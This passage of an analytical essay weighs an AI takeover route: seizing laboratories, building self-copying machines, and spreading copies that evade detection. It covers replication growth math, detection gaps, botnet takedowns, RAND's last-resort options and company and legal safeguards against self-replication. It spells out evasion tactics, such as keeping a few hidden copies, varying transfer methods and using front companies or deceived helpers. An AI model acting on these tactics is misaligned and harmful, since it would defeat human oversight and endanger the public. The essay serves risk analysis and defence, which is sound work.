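Running a few extra jobs on a laboratory's equipment is in one way easier to hide than sabotage, because it breaks nothing. The broken centrifuges at Natanz had to come out of the hall, and somebody could count them. But extra jobs can still leave physical evidence that an intruder cannot erase by falsifying readings, such as a stockroom emptier than the records imply or a freezer holding samples that nobody remembers ordering.

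The need to hide also limits how much an AI could do. The Ginkgo project used 480 plates in its six rounds. An intruder that secretly took one plate in every 20 would have had 24 plates, or about 9,200 tiny mixtures. That is enough for a good deal of research, but the mixtures together would contain very little material.

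## Whether control of a laboratory would give an AI physical power

The sixth premise of the takeover argument is that a laboratory's work yields physical power, meaning the ability to make and move things on a large scale. Most laboratories produce measurements and small samples, so the premise needs an explanation of how an AI would get from these to physical power.

Three claims about what a laboratory would give an AI are easily confused. The first is that the AI could learn things it could not work out by thinking alone. The second is that it could make a small amount of something dangerous, such as a biological weapon. The third and most ambitious is that it could begin an industrial base that no longer needs people, with mines, factories and power stations that keep its computers running and build more of them.

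### Knowledge, dangerous samples and industry

A laboratory would certainly teach an AI things. GPT-5 found a cheaper recipe for a protein at Ginkgo, and a superintelligent AI would presumably learn more from the same equipment. But an AI that discovered a better battery material would still need somebody's factory to make the batteries, and a robotic laboratory handles tiny quantities. Each of the 384 wells in a standard plate holds about a tenth of a millilitre. If GPT-5's 480 plates had all been full to the brim, they would have held

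480 × 384 × 0.1 ml ≈ 18 litres,

or about two buckets.

Even a small quantity of something dangerous can do great harm, which is a good reason to protect laboratories from human criminals as well as from AIs. But the ability to harm people would not enable an AI to replace those who mine the fuel, repair the power lines and make the chips it runs on. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting report Karnofsky drew on, points out in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (January 2026) that AIs would have to be able to sustain themselves before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too.

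An AI might instead use a dangerous sample to threaten people into building what it wants. People who work under threat have not consented, so this would count as physical power for as long as they obeyed. But this kind of control seems hard to sustain. Governments with nuclear weapons have rarely been able to force other countries to run factories for them. The AI would also have to reveal itself to make the threat, which would give the people it threatened a strong reason to look for its computers.

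An AI could have knowledge and a dangerous sample and still be far from having industrial capacity. It would be much closer if the sample could copy itself and build other things, because the sample's initial size would then hardly matter.

### Growing from something microscopic

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that control of a laboratory could give an AI physical power. Their main evidence is that living cells are already microscopic factories that copy themselves and accept instructions. Some algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble whatever protein the instructions specify. Proteins can also help to build things that aren't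 protein, such as bone.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a designer could do much better than evolution, which can only make small changes to what already exists. One of a giraffe's nerves runs from the brain down the whole neck, around an artery near the heart and back up to the throat, about 15 feet in all. The giraffe inherited this route from fish, where it made sense. Evolution also builds mostly with proteins, and the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Aircraft can carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines made of stronger materials to outdo cells similarly.

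Repeated doubling makes the small start unimportant. A bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so growing from that to a tonne is a 10¹⁸-fold increase, or about 60 doublings. That takes two months at one doubling a day, or two and a half days at one an hour, the rate that the If Anyone Builds It website takes from the engineer Eric Drexler's designs.

Yet algae have been doubling for a very long time without covering the planet, because they run short of nutrients and light, and because other organisms eat them. Drexler described a similar limit in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined a machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds in a bottle of chemicals. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be over 68 billion machines if the chemicals lasted. To multiply outside the bottle, the machine would have to collect its own energy and raw materials, which would make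 it much harder to design.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would probably develop something at least as powerful as these machines, but they expect humanity to lose even if it didn't. They deliberately left such machines out of the takeover story in their book, where the AI can manage without them because people work for it at first. An AI that relied on a seized laboratory instead of human helpers would need the machines much more.

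### Molecular manufacturing and its critics

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random and some react. Drexler proposed holding reactive molecules in chosen positions and pressing them together so that they bond where the designer wants. The reaction is called mechanosynthesis, and building products this way is called molecular manufacturing. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed gears a few thousand atoms in size, computers made of sliding rods, and desktop factories in which fixed machines pass parts along conveyor belts.

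The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. He argued that the fingers would not fit, because they are made of atoms too, and that the atoms they held would stick to them. In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler's machines, however, were meant to guide molecules mechanically, without water.

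Smalley did not show that the idea breaks the laws of chemistry. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had himself criticized Drexler's plans. Moriarty thought that Smalley had raised some important criticisms but had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis, and that his objections to its chemistry were flawed. No known law forbids Drexler's proposal, but nobody knew how to carry it out.

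Attempts to build a nanofactory did not get far. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s, planned to complete three of its four stages by 2023 and to have factories on the market by 2030. Almost all its publications were calculations. One simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool that small can hold atoms only by bonding to them, and it has to break the bond to let go. In the simulation, the better version of the tool failed to release the atoms in four tries out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time.

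An experiment could have shown which simulation was right, but the project never got that far. Moriarty ran its only experimental team, which spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few poor images of the surface. The team then switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and flipped pairs of atoms back and forth with the tip of a microscope.

The field has revived a little since. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by a researcher who worked on the earlier calculations, dates the last of those papers to 2011. It describes a new experiment in which a team placed designed molecules on silicon and imaged them individually. The experiment is still far from a factory. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had used such microscopes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, although IBM researchers had spelled out the company's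 name in xenon atoms more than thirty years earlier.

Molecular machines built from biological materials have done better. Researchers can fold DNA into boxes and other shapes, and one team used a folded-DNA device against tumours in mice. One reason is the money that medicine attracts. Another may be that metal parts and electronic switches are hard to make inside a tiny machine that also has to copy itself. Replacing them with charged particles and flexible molecules in water produces something rather like a cell, which would probably share many of a cell's limits.

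Yudkowsky and Soares reply that failed designs don't show that a goal is impossible, since many flying machines failed before one flew. That is a strong answer to the claim that molecular manufacturing can never work. But the laboratory scenario also requires the AI to succeed soon, with equipment that people built for other purposes, and before the staff notice. Better theory would not remove most of the Nottingham team's difficulties with diamond, such as restoring a damaged microscope tip and preparing a clean surface. A superintelligent AI would need fewer attempts, but it would still have to do that work or get somebody to do it.

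### How many experiments a superintelligent AI would need

Even very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept in another essay on the site, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping would still take an hour, so the whole trip would be only 2.5 times as fast.

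They argue that thinking can replace much of the waiting for experimental results. An AI might find the answer in existing data, devise a quicker test, or run many crude tests at once and sort out the results afterwards. It might also build a device that works whichever of several theories is true. People already do some of this when experiments are expensive. For example, engineers plan space probes far more carefully than software, and equip the probes with general-purpose instruments that they can redirect from Earth.

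If a project needs ten rounds of day-long experiments, and people need 30 days of thought before each round, they finish in 310 days. An AI that thinks almost instantly finishes in ten days, and thinking faster wouldn't save any more time. If it chooses its experiments well enough to need only three rounds, it finishes in three days. But if each round takes a month, as it may when something has to grow or wear out, three rounds still take three months. An AI working secretly in somebody else's laboratory would have to stay hidden that whole time.

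Preparing for several possible answers, instead of running experiments to find the right one, helps only when there are few possibilities. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a device that works in all of them may be harder to build than the experiments would have been to run.

The If Anyone Builds It website uses Einstein to show how much a good mind can do with little data. It says that general relativity waited eight years for a test on new observations, during the eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers could already tell it was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years run from Einstein's first prediction in 1911, but he didn't finish the theory until 1915. The first prediction was also wrong, giving only half the true bending of starlight. Einstein corrected it by further thought before anyone had measured the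 effect, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point. But although the 1911 figure came from an exceptional mind, anyone who had relied on it before he corrected it would have been badly misled.

Gravity also follows a simple law, while a laboratory's contents are messier. For example, GPT-5 could not have learned from the scientific literature that some of Ginkgo's stock solutions needed changing. A superintelligent AI might have suspected the problem sooner and designed a better check, but a person or machine would still have had to run it.

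#### The limits of simulation

An AI could avoid some experiments by simulating them. For molecules, the most accurate methods in common use need computing time that grows with roughly the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule ten times as large takes about ten million times as long. With faster methods, the time grows with about the third power, so the same increase in size multiplies it by only about 1,000. But these methods can have errors larger than the energy difference that determines whether a reaction happens.

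These figures describe existing methods, and a superintelligent AI might invent better ones. An exact calculation of how a large protein folds is also out of reach, yet AI models now predict the shapes of most proteins well because they learned from a public archive of structures that scientists had spent about fifty years measuring. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that an accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. Much of that data has yet to be collected for a machine unlike anything that exists.

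#### Proofs and experiments

In 2026, AI models solved several famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This makes it much harder to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know. It also lends some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, because a great deal of fast thinking was enough to solve problems that seemed to need many more years of human effort.

But a computer can check a proof without a laboratory, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures using only computing time. In laboratory work, by contrast, GPT-5 got six rounds of results from Ginkgo's robots in six months. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence about how well AI can reason but weak evidence about how quickly it could develop a new physical technology. They matter most where the obstacle is mathematical. For example, a much better algorithm for simulating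 molecules would reduce the number of experiments an AI needed, though it would still need some to confirm that the simulation was right.

### An industry without people

An AI with a finished design would still need a working factory, and the factory would need suppliers. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra said that much of the disagreement about AI in general comes from different views on how much it will speed up science, infrastructure and manufacturing.

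The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take one of the more sceptical views and argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that many steps lie between an improvement in AI and its effects on the world. They say that benefits and harms come when people use a system, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside it. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan adds, in slides about the same project, that AI now has to learn by doing, so the speed of adoption limits the speed of innovation.

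Some of those limits would not constrain an escaped AI, which would not wait for a regulator's approval or for cautious customers to change their habits. But it would still need ore, electricity, spare parts and practice, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about these limits applies to it almost as well as to a commercial product.

Cotra calls the end point a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AIs and machines that could keep making more of themselves if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she thinks this is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

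Lee's doubts come partly from watching simple robots spread slowly. About six years before the conversation, he visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere, probably because of repairs, staffing and thin profits. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, other people might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of those who run particular machines.

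Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of that knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also argues that more capable AIs should be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This second reply is persuasive if a superintelligent AI has time and a factory to practise in, but less so if it has only a single laboratory, because it cannot learn to run a chip factory by operating a liquid handler.

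*The AI industrial explosion part 5* presents a more optimistic view of automation. It uses US economic data to estimate which occupations an economy would need if it made only robots, chips and what is required to produce them, then sorts the tasks in those occupations by what a machine would have to do.

| Kind of work | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary without people, or possible from a desk | More than half |
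| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% |
| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | About 17% |
| Manual work outdoors | About 11% |
| Manual maintenance and repair | About 6% |

According to the article, an AI with human-level abilities could do most of this with robots that already exist or would not be hard to build. In its account, installation and repair are the hardest part, because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. A factory that cannot repair itself will eventually stop, even though installation and repair are only 6% of the work. The estimate may also miss some work done abroad, because the United States imports many of its chips and materials.

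This imaginary economy leaves out consumer services and most research. The article calls automating science "beside the point" for expanding production once the designs exist. If that is right, an AI could get some of its designs from a seized laboratory, but most of the industry would have to come from elsewhere.

#### From human workers to molecular machines

The research organisation Forethought wrote in 2025 about an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide it into three phases. In the first, AI directs human labour. In the second, machines reproduce without human workers. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, which is close to what Drexler proposed. They discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits natural resources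 would impose.

The time such growth takes depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Going from $10 million of equipment to $100 trillion takes about 23 doublings, which is less than six months at one doubling a week and about 23 years at one a year. But this growth requires equipment that can make more equipment, and a laboratory's robots, which do tasks such as filling plates, can't build more robots.

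In Forethought's sequence, human workers come first and molecular machines last. A seized laboratory would matter most if an AI could develop the machines first. Cotra and Lee discuss how a superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in biology laboratories to make small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to do this, but thinks the technology might take decades to develop. Cotra doesn't give this route a high probability, but finds it hard to argue that the probability is very low.

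Control of a laboratory would give an AI physical power if self-copying machines are possible, if the laboratory's equipment is enough to make the first ones, and if the AI needs few enough experiments to finish before somebody stops it. Cells are good evidence that self-copying machines are possible. There is no direct evidence for the other two conditions, and the history of mechanosynthesis counts somewhat against them.

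### Ordering, hiring and being invited in

An AI could avoid much of the risk of breaking into a laboratory by becoming a customer. If the rogue agents in METR's scenario made $200 million a year, they could pay for up to 800 contracts at Emerald Cloud Lab's reported starting price of $250,000. Technicians would buy the ingredients, refill the machines and ship the product, tasks an intruder would have to arrange without arousing suspicion. Research companies routinely pay outside laboratories for experiments, so the orders need not look strange.

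A customer must pass identity checks and submit each job for review, and the provider can refuse. Seizing a laboratory would therefore be most useful to an AI that wanted work no honest provider would accept, mainly work involving dangerous samples. Such work would do the least to help the AI build its own industry. For ordinary research, breaking in would save the AI some money and paperwork but expose it to discovery.

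An AI could also hire, persuade or deceive people. Cotra suggests that a population of AIs might get by with unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AIs tell them. Lee agrees that such a society could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse to live in it. Cotra guesses that existing AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but thinks that with millions of capable robots the number needed might fall to thousands. Lee thinks it would remain far higher, because the last 1% of each job is spread around the world. For example, if the AIs need a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

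The number of helpers matters because a few people are easier to win over than many, and a smaller group is more likely to keep a secret. If each helper who knows the truth has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, ten helpers have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for that year, a hundred have a 37% chance, and a thousand have almost no chance. An AI could avoid this problem by using an apparently normal company whose employees don't know the truth, although they may still refuse a strange instruction or report it.

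Readers of *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* argued about how much an AI could do with such a company. One doubted that an AI acting as chief executive would really control the business. The reader said it could negotiate a merger but couldn't just order scientists to start making weapons, and that competition law would limit the company's size. Another replied that a firm like Google could buy robot makers or biology companies without giving a reason, and that outsiders would probably invent plausible reasons for it. Both seem right, because the head of a company has much more freedom to acquire things than to use them in ways that would horrify the staff.

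An AI may not need a company of its own, because people are already building laboratories for AI to direct. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AIs can do it, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. An AI that did useful work could gain access to better and better equipment by waiting. The owners would also help it with deliveries and repairs, which an intruder couldn't count on.

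People who hand over control in this way can set limits on it, and they can take it back as long as they can manage without the AI. Ajeya Cotra describes a much later stage when they no longer could, because machines would be better than people at every measurable physical task and every country would rely entirely on an automated military. Cotra thinks it would then be trivial for AI systems to take over if they wanted to. They would not need to seize a laboratory, because people would already have given them control of the factories.

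## Whether people could find and stop the copies

The seventh premise of the takeover argument is that people do not stop the AI in time. A laboratory's owners can end the work there by cutting the power, but copies of the AI on other computers would keep running. To stop the AI altogether, people would have to find those copies and remove them faster than new ones appear.

### Growth and removal

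Whether a population of copies grows depends on the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use the same ratio for infections. Above one, the population grows. Below one, it dies out. The ratio is

tries per day × days before removal × chance that a try succeeds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy tries to copy itself 10 times a day and 3% of tries succeed. If people remove each copy after two days, it has made 20 tries and, on average, 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 new copies. A thousand copies then produce 600, those produce 360, and the tenth generation has about six. If removal takes ten days, each copy makes 100 tries and three new copies, so a single copy has about 59,000 descendants in the tenth generation. The number of copies holds steady if removal takes a little over three days.

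Defenders can also lower the ratio by repairing computers. If the ratio starts at three, protecting just over two thirds of the vulnerable machines brings it below one. It also falls on its own as the copies use up the easy targets, which is why the Toronto worm slowed down.

Luck also matters when there are only a few copies. With a ratio of three, a single copy has about a 6% chance that its line will die out, mainly because all 100 of its tries may fail. With ten copies at the start, the chance that every line dies out is almost zero. So people have much better odds of stopping the AI if they act while it is on only one or two outside computers.

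But an AI might keep a few hidden copies instead of multiplying. Suppose it keeps five, and people have a 1% chance of finding each one in any given week. If the discoveries are independent, people have about a 41% chance of finding a particular copy within a year but only about a 1% chance of finding all five. In practice, finding the first copy would teach investigators what to look for, unless the AI had hidden each one differently. The models that AISI tested in 2025 still had difficulty keeping access to a computer for long.

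### What gives a copy away

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, has warned that people may soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside human control. This is because, as he writes in a study with Air and colleagues, there is "no single off switch" once an agent has left its original computers and begun to replicate, so people have to disable every copy.

Outside experts who spoke to Live Science thought the copies would be easy to notice. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, the chief AI officer of a consultancy, said a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too many resources. He is more worried about criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

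People may notice the copying because the files are large. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection used at full capacity, the 119-gigabyte Qwen model in Palisade's main experiment takes about 16 minutes to transfer, and a 2.5-terabyte model takes about five and a half hours. People may also notice the copy's heavy use of accelerators once it is running.

Air and colleagues agree that transfers, chip use and network scans are all visible in principle, but they list four reasons why people might still miss them. The agents moved the weights in several different ways, and they set up each new computer differently, so defenders could not search for just one pattern. Organisations that work with AI also move large models and start new ones all the time. Finally, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the security company Mandiant had put the median time organisations took to detect an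 intruder at ten days.

The third reason considerably weakens the experts' reply, because the computers best suited to running a large model belong mostly to organisations where files of several hundred gigabytes are normal. Such a file would stand out at an accountancy firm, but those firms rarely have the accelerators to run the model.

The sooner defenders detect a copy, the higher the success rate it needs to replace itself. A copy that makes one try per hour for ten days makes 240 tries, so only about 0.4% of them need to succeed. If defenders detect it within one day, about 4% must succeed, and if they detect it within two hours, half must. These figures assume that the copy always has another suitable computer to try, which Palisade did not test. Mandiant's median also covers intruders who were often trying to stay quiet, and a program that attacks a new computer every hour would probably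 attract attention much sooner.

The experts are therefore probably right about a large model that spreads quickly through well-monitored networks. Ladish's warning is more convincing for a small model, or for a large one that makes a few copies and stops. A superintelligent AI could choose between these strategies, and it would presumably know how defenders monitor their networks.

### Household devices and earlier botnets

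Hardly anyone monitors televisions, ovens and other household devices. Nobody could centrally shut down the worm that Zhou and Freeman describe on these devices, but it would spread slowly. A population that doubles every three days grows about tenfold in ten days, compared with about a thousandfold if it doubles daily. Slow doubling therefore gives people time to respond, if somebody notices the worm.

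A slow worm can still have a high growth ratio. Suppose that one attempt to infect another group of devices takes 20,000 tokens. At the 0.39 tokens per second that the 15 television boxes generated, each attempt would take about 14 hours, so a group would make fewer than two a day. Suppose also that 3% of attempts succeed and that nobody cleans the devices for six months, since owners have little reason to look for an intruder in a television box that still plays films. Each group would then infect about nine others.

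People have some experience of this problem from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Google said in July 2025 that one botnet, BadBox 2.0, had infected more than 10 million devices running an open version of Android, including television boxes. Many were infected before they reached the buyer. Police forces and technology companies have disrupted several large botnets, with mixed results.

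| Botnet | What the response achieved | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker (response from 2009) | Companies and researchers blocked the web addresses through which its makers could send orders | Nearly a million machines still infected six years later |
| Gameover Zeus (2014) | Authorities cut nearly all the active machines off from the criminals, though the botnet had no central server | Most of the machines still infected a month later |
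| Emotet (2021) | Police in eight countries seized its servers and used them to remove the program from infected computers | A new version appeared within ten months |

Gameover Zeus is the most encouraging case because defenders disrupted it even though its infected machines passed orders to one another and it had no single server to seize. But in the first two cases, the defenders succeeded by cutting the infected machines off from the people who gave the orders. An infected machine that receives no orders is fairly harmless, even if nobody removes the malware. An AI copy that carries its own weights needs no orders and would keep working without them.

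Emotet's return shows that malware can recover from a takedown. Suppose a takedown removes 99% of 10,000 copies, and each copy left still produces three new ones on average. The 100 remaining copies then have 8,100 descendants in the fourth generation. A takedown has a lasting effect only if it removes every copy or if people also repair the flaws that let the copies spread.

Defenders can now use AI to help find and clean infected computers, which they couldn't do against these botnets. Internet providers can also see traffic from devices that their owners never check, and can disconnect those devices.

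### Last-resort measures

If ordinary takedowns failed, a government might consider measures that affect everyone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines three such measures. Vermeer imagines an AI that has spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He considers only measures that the United States might take quickly, by itself and with worldwide effect, which excludes local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

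The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics, though the blast itself would not hit anything on the ground. The pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse's strength about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need in order to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

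The government could instead try to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

- **Stopping the routing of traffic.** This would require control of nearly all the largest backbone networks, many of which are outside the United States.
- **Shutting down the system that turns website names into numerical addresses.** Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
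- **Disconnecting the cables.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Satellites and private links would carry some traffic even without them.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt payments, public safety and the control of infrastructure. It would lower the growth ratio for a while by reducing the number of attempts to spread, but the copies would still be there when the connection returned. People would also have to organise the clean-up while the internet was down.

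The third option is to release other software against the AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the computers the AI is using and leave it less processing power. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would look for the copies and delete them. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, though they are highly speculative. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen computers. But a hunter with enough independence to beat the rogue AI might itself escape control, and restrictions to prevent this might make it lose.

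Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. RAND's *Infinite Potential* also stresses preparation. It describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players first needed to establish who or what was behind the attack, because other countries' responses would depend on the answer.

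This pessimism applies less to the AI in the takeover argument. Vermeer's AI can already survive without people, whereas an AI that is still trying to gain physical power depends on them for electricity and repairs. If it also needs large groups of accelerators, it can run in far fewer places, and the owners can switch those off one at a time. Vermeer says that less destructive measures would probably be better where people can identify specific targets. An AI that nobody can locate, or one small enough to run almost anywhere, would be harder to stop.

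### Safeguards for each premise

People can also try to prevent the earlier steps, because this route fails if any one premise is false. Training an AI not to want extra resources would make the first premise false, if developers could be sure the training had worked. The other safeguards do not depend on the AI's goals.

| Safeguard | Premise it could make false | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
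| Protecting the weights | 2: the AI can copy itself elsewhere | Company practice, with some legal duties in the EU and California |
| Checks by companies that rent out computing power | 3: it can get enough computing power | Mostly company practice |
| Separating laboratory equipment from the internet | 4: it can break into laboratories | Practice in some laboratories |
| A person's approval at the machine | 5: the computers control the work | Practice in some laboratories |
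| Checks on laboratory customers and orders | 6: the work yields physical power | Mostly company practice |
| Monitoring and emergency shutdown | 7: people do not stop it in time | Company practice |

#### Weights and computing power

The large size of a model's files helps defenders. The stronger protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying out 2.5 terabytes would take 250 days. A 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) also describes requiring several people to authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

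Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much stronger security across the industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. This would be roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic does not promise to reach this level regardless of what competitors do, but it has committed to ambitious security research and to collecting logs of all critical AI development, which it would use AI to search for suspicious behaviour.

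OpenAI has concentrated on containing and stopping models on its own computers. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which the company announced on 9 November 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing power for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A 35-second stop would be very effective against an AI that was still only on OpenAI's computers, but it cannot stop a copy on somebody else's server.

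Companies that rent out AI chips could verify their customers' identities and investigate unexplained use. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, calls on governments to require developers and the companies that host models to secure the systems they control, which suggests that such duties are not yet general. Customer checks wouldn't stop an AI that takes over someone else's account, though monitoring for unusual use might.

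#### Laboratories

Separating instruments from the internet is the most direct defence against a remote intruder. The newest high-containment laboratories do this, but cloud labs can't easily do the same. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires many research organisations to manage the risks to their networks, but not to disconnect their equipment.

Requiring a person to approve jobs at the machine helps even after an intruder has got in. It works best if the equipment cannot start until somebody operates a physical control that no software can reach. But the person has to understand what they are approving. A technician who approves 50 routine jobs a day will probably approve the intruder's job too, especially if the screen shows a false description. A scientist who planned the week's experiments is much harder to fool, but has less time to stand beside the machine.

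Checks on customers and orders mainly block an AI that pays a laboratory instead of breaking into one. They also affect an intruder that needs materials the laboratory doesn't have, since somebody must order them from a supplier. Many companies that make DNA to order have voluntarily screened customers and orders for years, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory.

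The physical safeguards have an advantage over the digital ones. A superintelligent AI might find flaws in the software that guards the weights and watches for intruders, but it could not send data through a disconnected cable. It could still try to persuade someone to reconnect the cable, so these safeguards depend on people.

### Company and legal rules on self-replication

Developers once treated self-replication alone as a warning sign that called for stronger protections. Air and colleagues report that both Anthropic and OpenAI have moved away from this approach, and the companies' documents largely support this.

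Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, made autonomous replication one of the abilities that would trigger its third level of safeguards. The 2024 version replaced this with a "checkpoint", which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint called for closer study but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed replication from the thresholds.

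Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which was current in July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The policy no longer has a separate threshold for self-replication. However, under the threshold for misaligned AI, a developer is expected to argue convincingly that its AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe irreversibly more likely. A model that seemed likely to escape would arguably fail that test, so Anthropic still treats the danger as relevant.

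The policy's introduction explains the 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The introduction gives no separate reason for dropping replication. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

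OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, included replication under "model autonomy", one of four categories OpenAI tracked. The second, from April 2025, instead lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a research category. OpenAI says that abilities in these research categories could cause severe harm but do not yet meet all its conditions for tracking, which include a plausible and measurable path to such harm. As Air and colleagues point out, replication therefore no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

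That reasoning was easier to defend in April 2025 than it is now. Palisade has since measured replication from break-in to working copy in experiments, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its Astra models came close to the framework's critical threshold for hacking. The framework's classification of replication may change too.

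GovAI describes company frameworks like these as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft or escape of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a model copied itself out and hurt nobody, the developer might still have to report it under another heading, for instance if the model had deceived the developer to get past the controls.

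The EU's rules are more explicit. The preamble to its AI Act lists self-replication among the possible risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act requires their developers to assess such risks and provide adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. It names self-replication as a possible source of "loss of control", one of four risks that signatories must always assess. They must also guard against models that try to remove their own weights. If weights get out, by theft or by the model's own action, the developer must make an initial report to the EU's AI Office within five days.

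The code does not ban models that can replicate. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office can question them. The code also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Telling such a model to break into computers is a crime in most countries. If the model does so by itself, the police may have nobody to arrest and will still have to find the copies.
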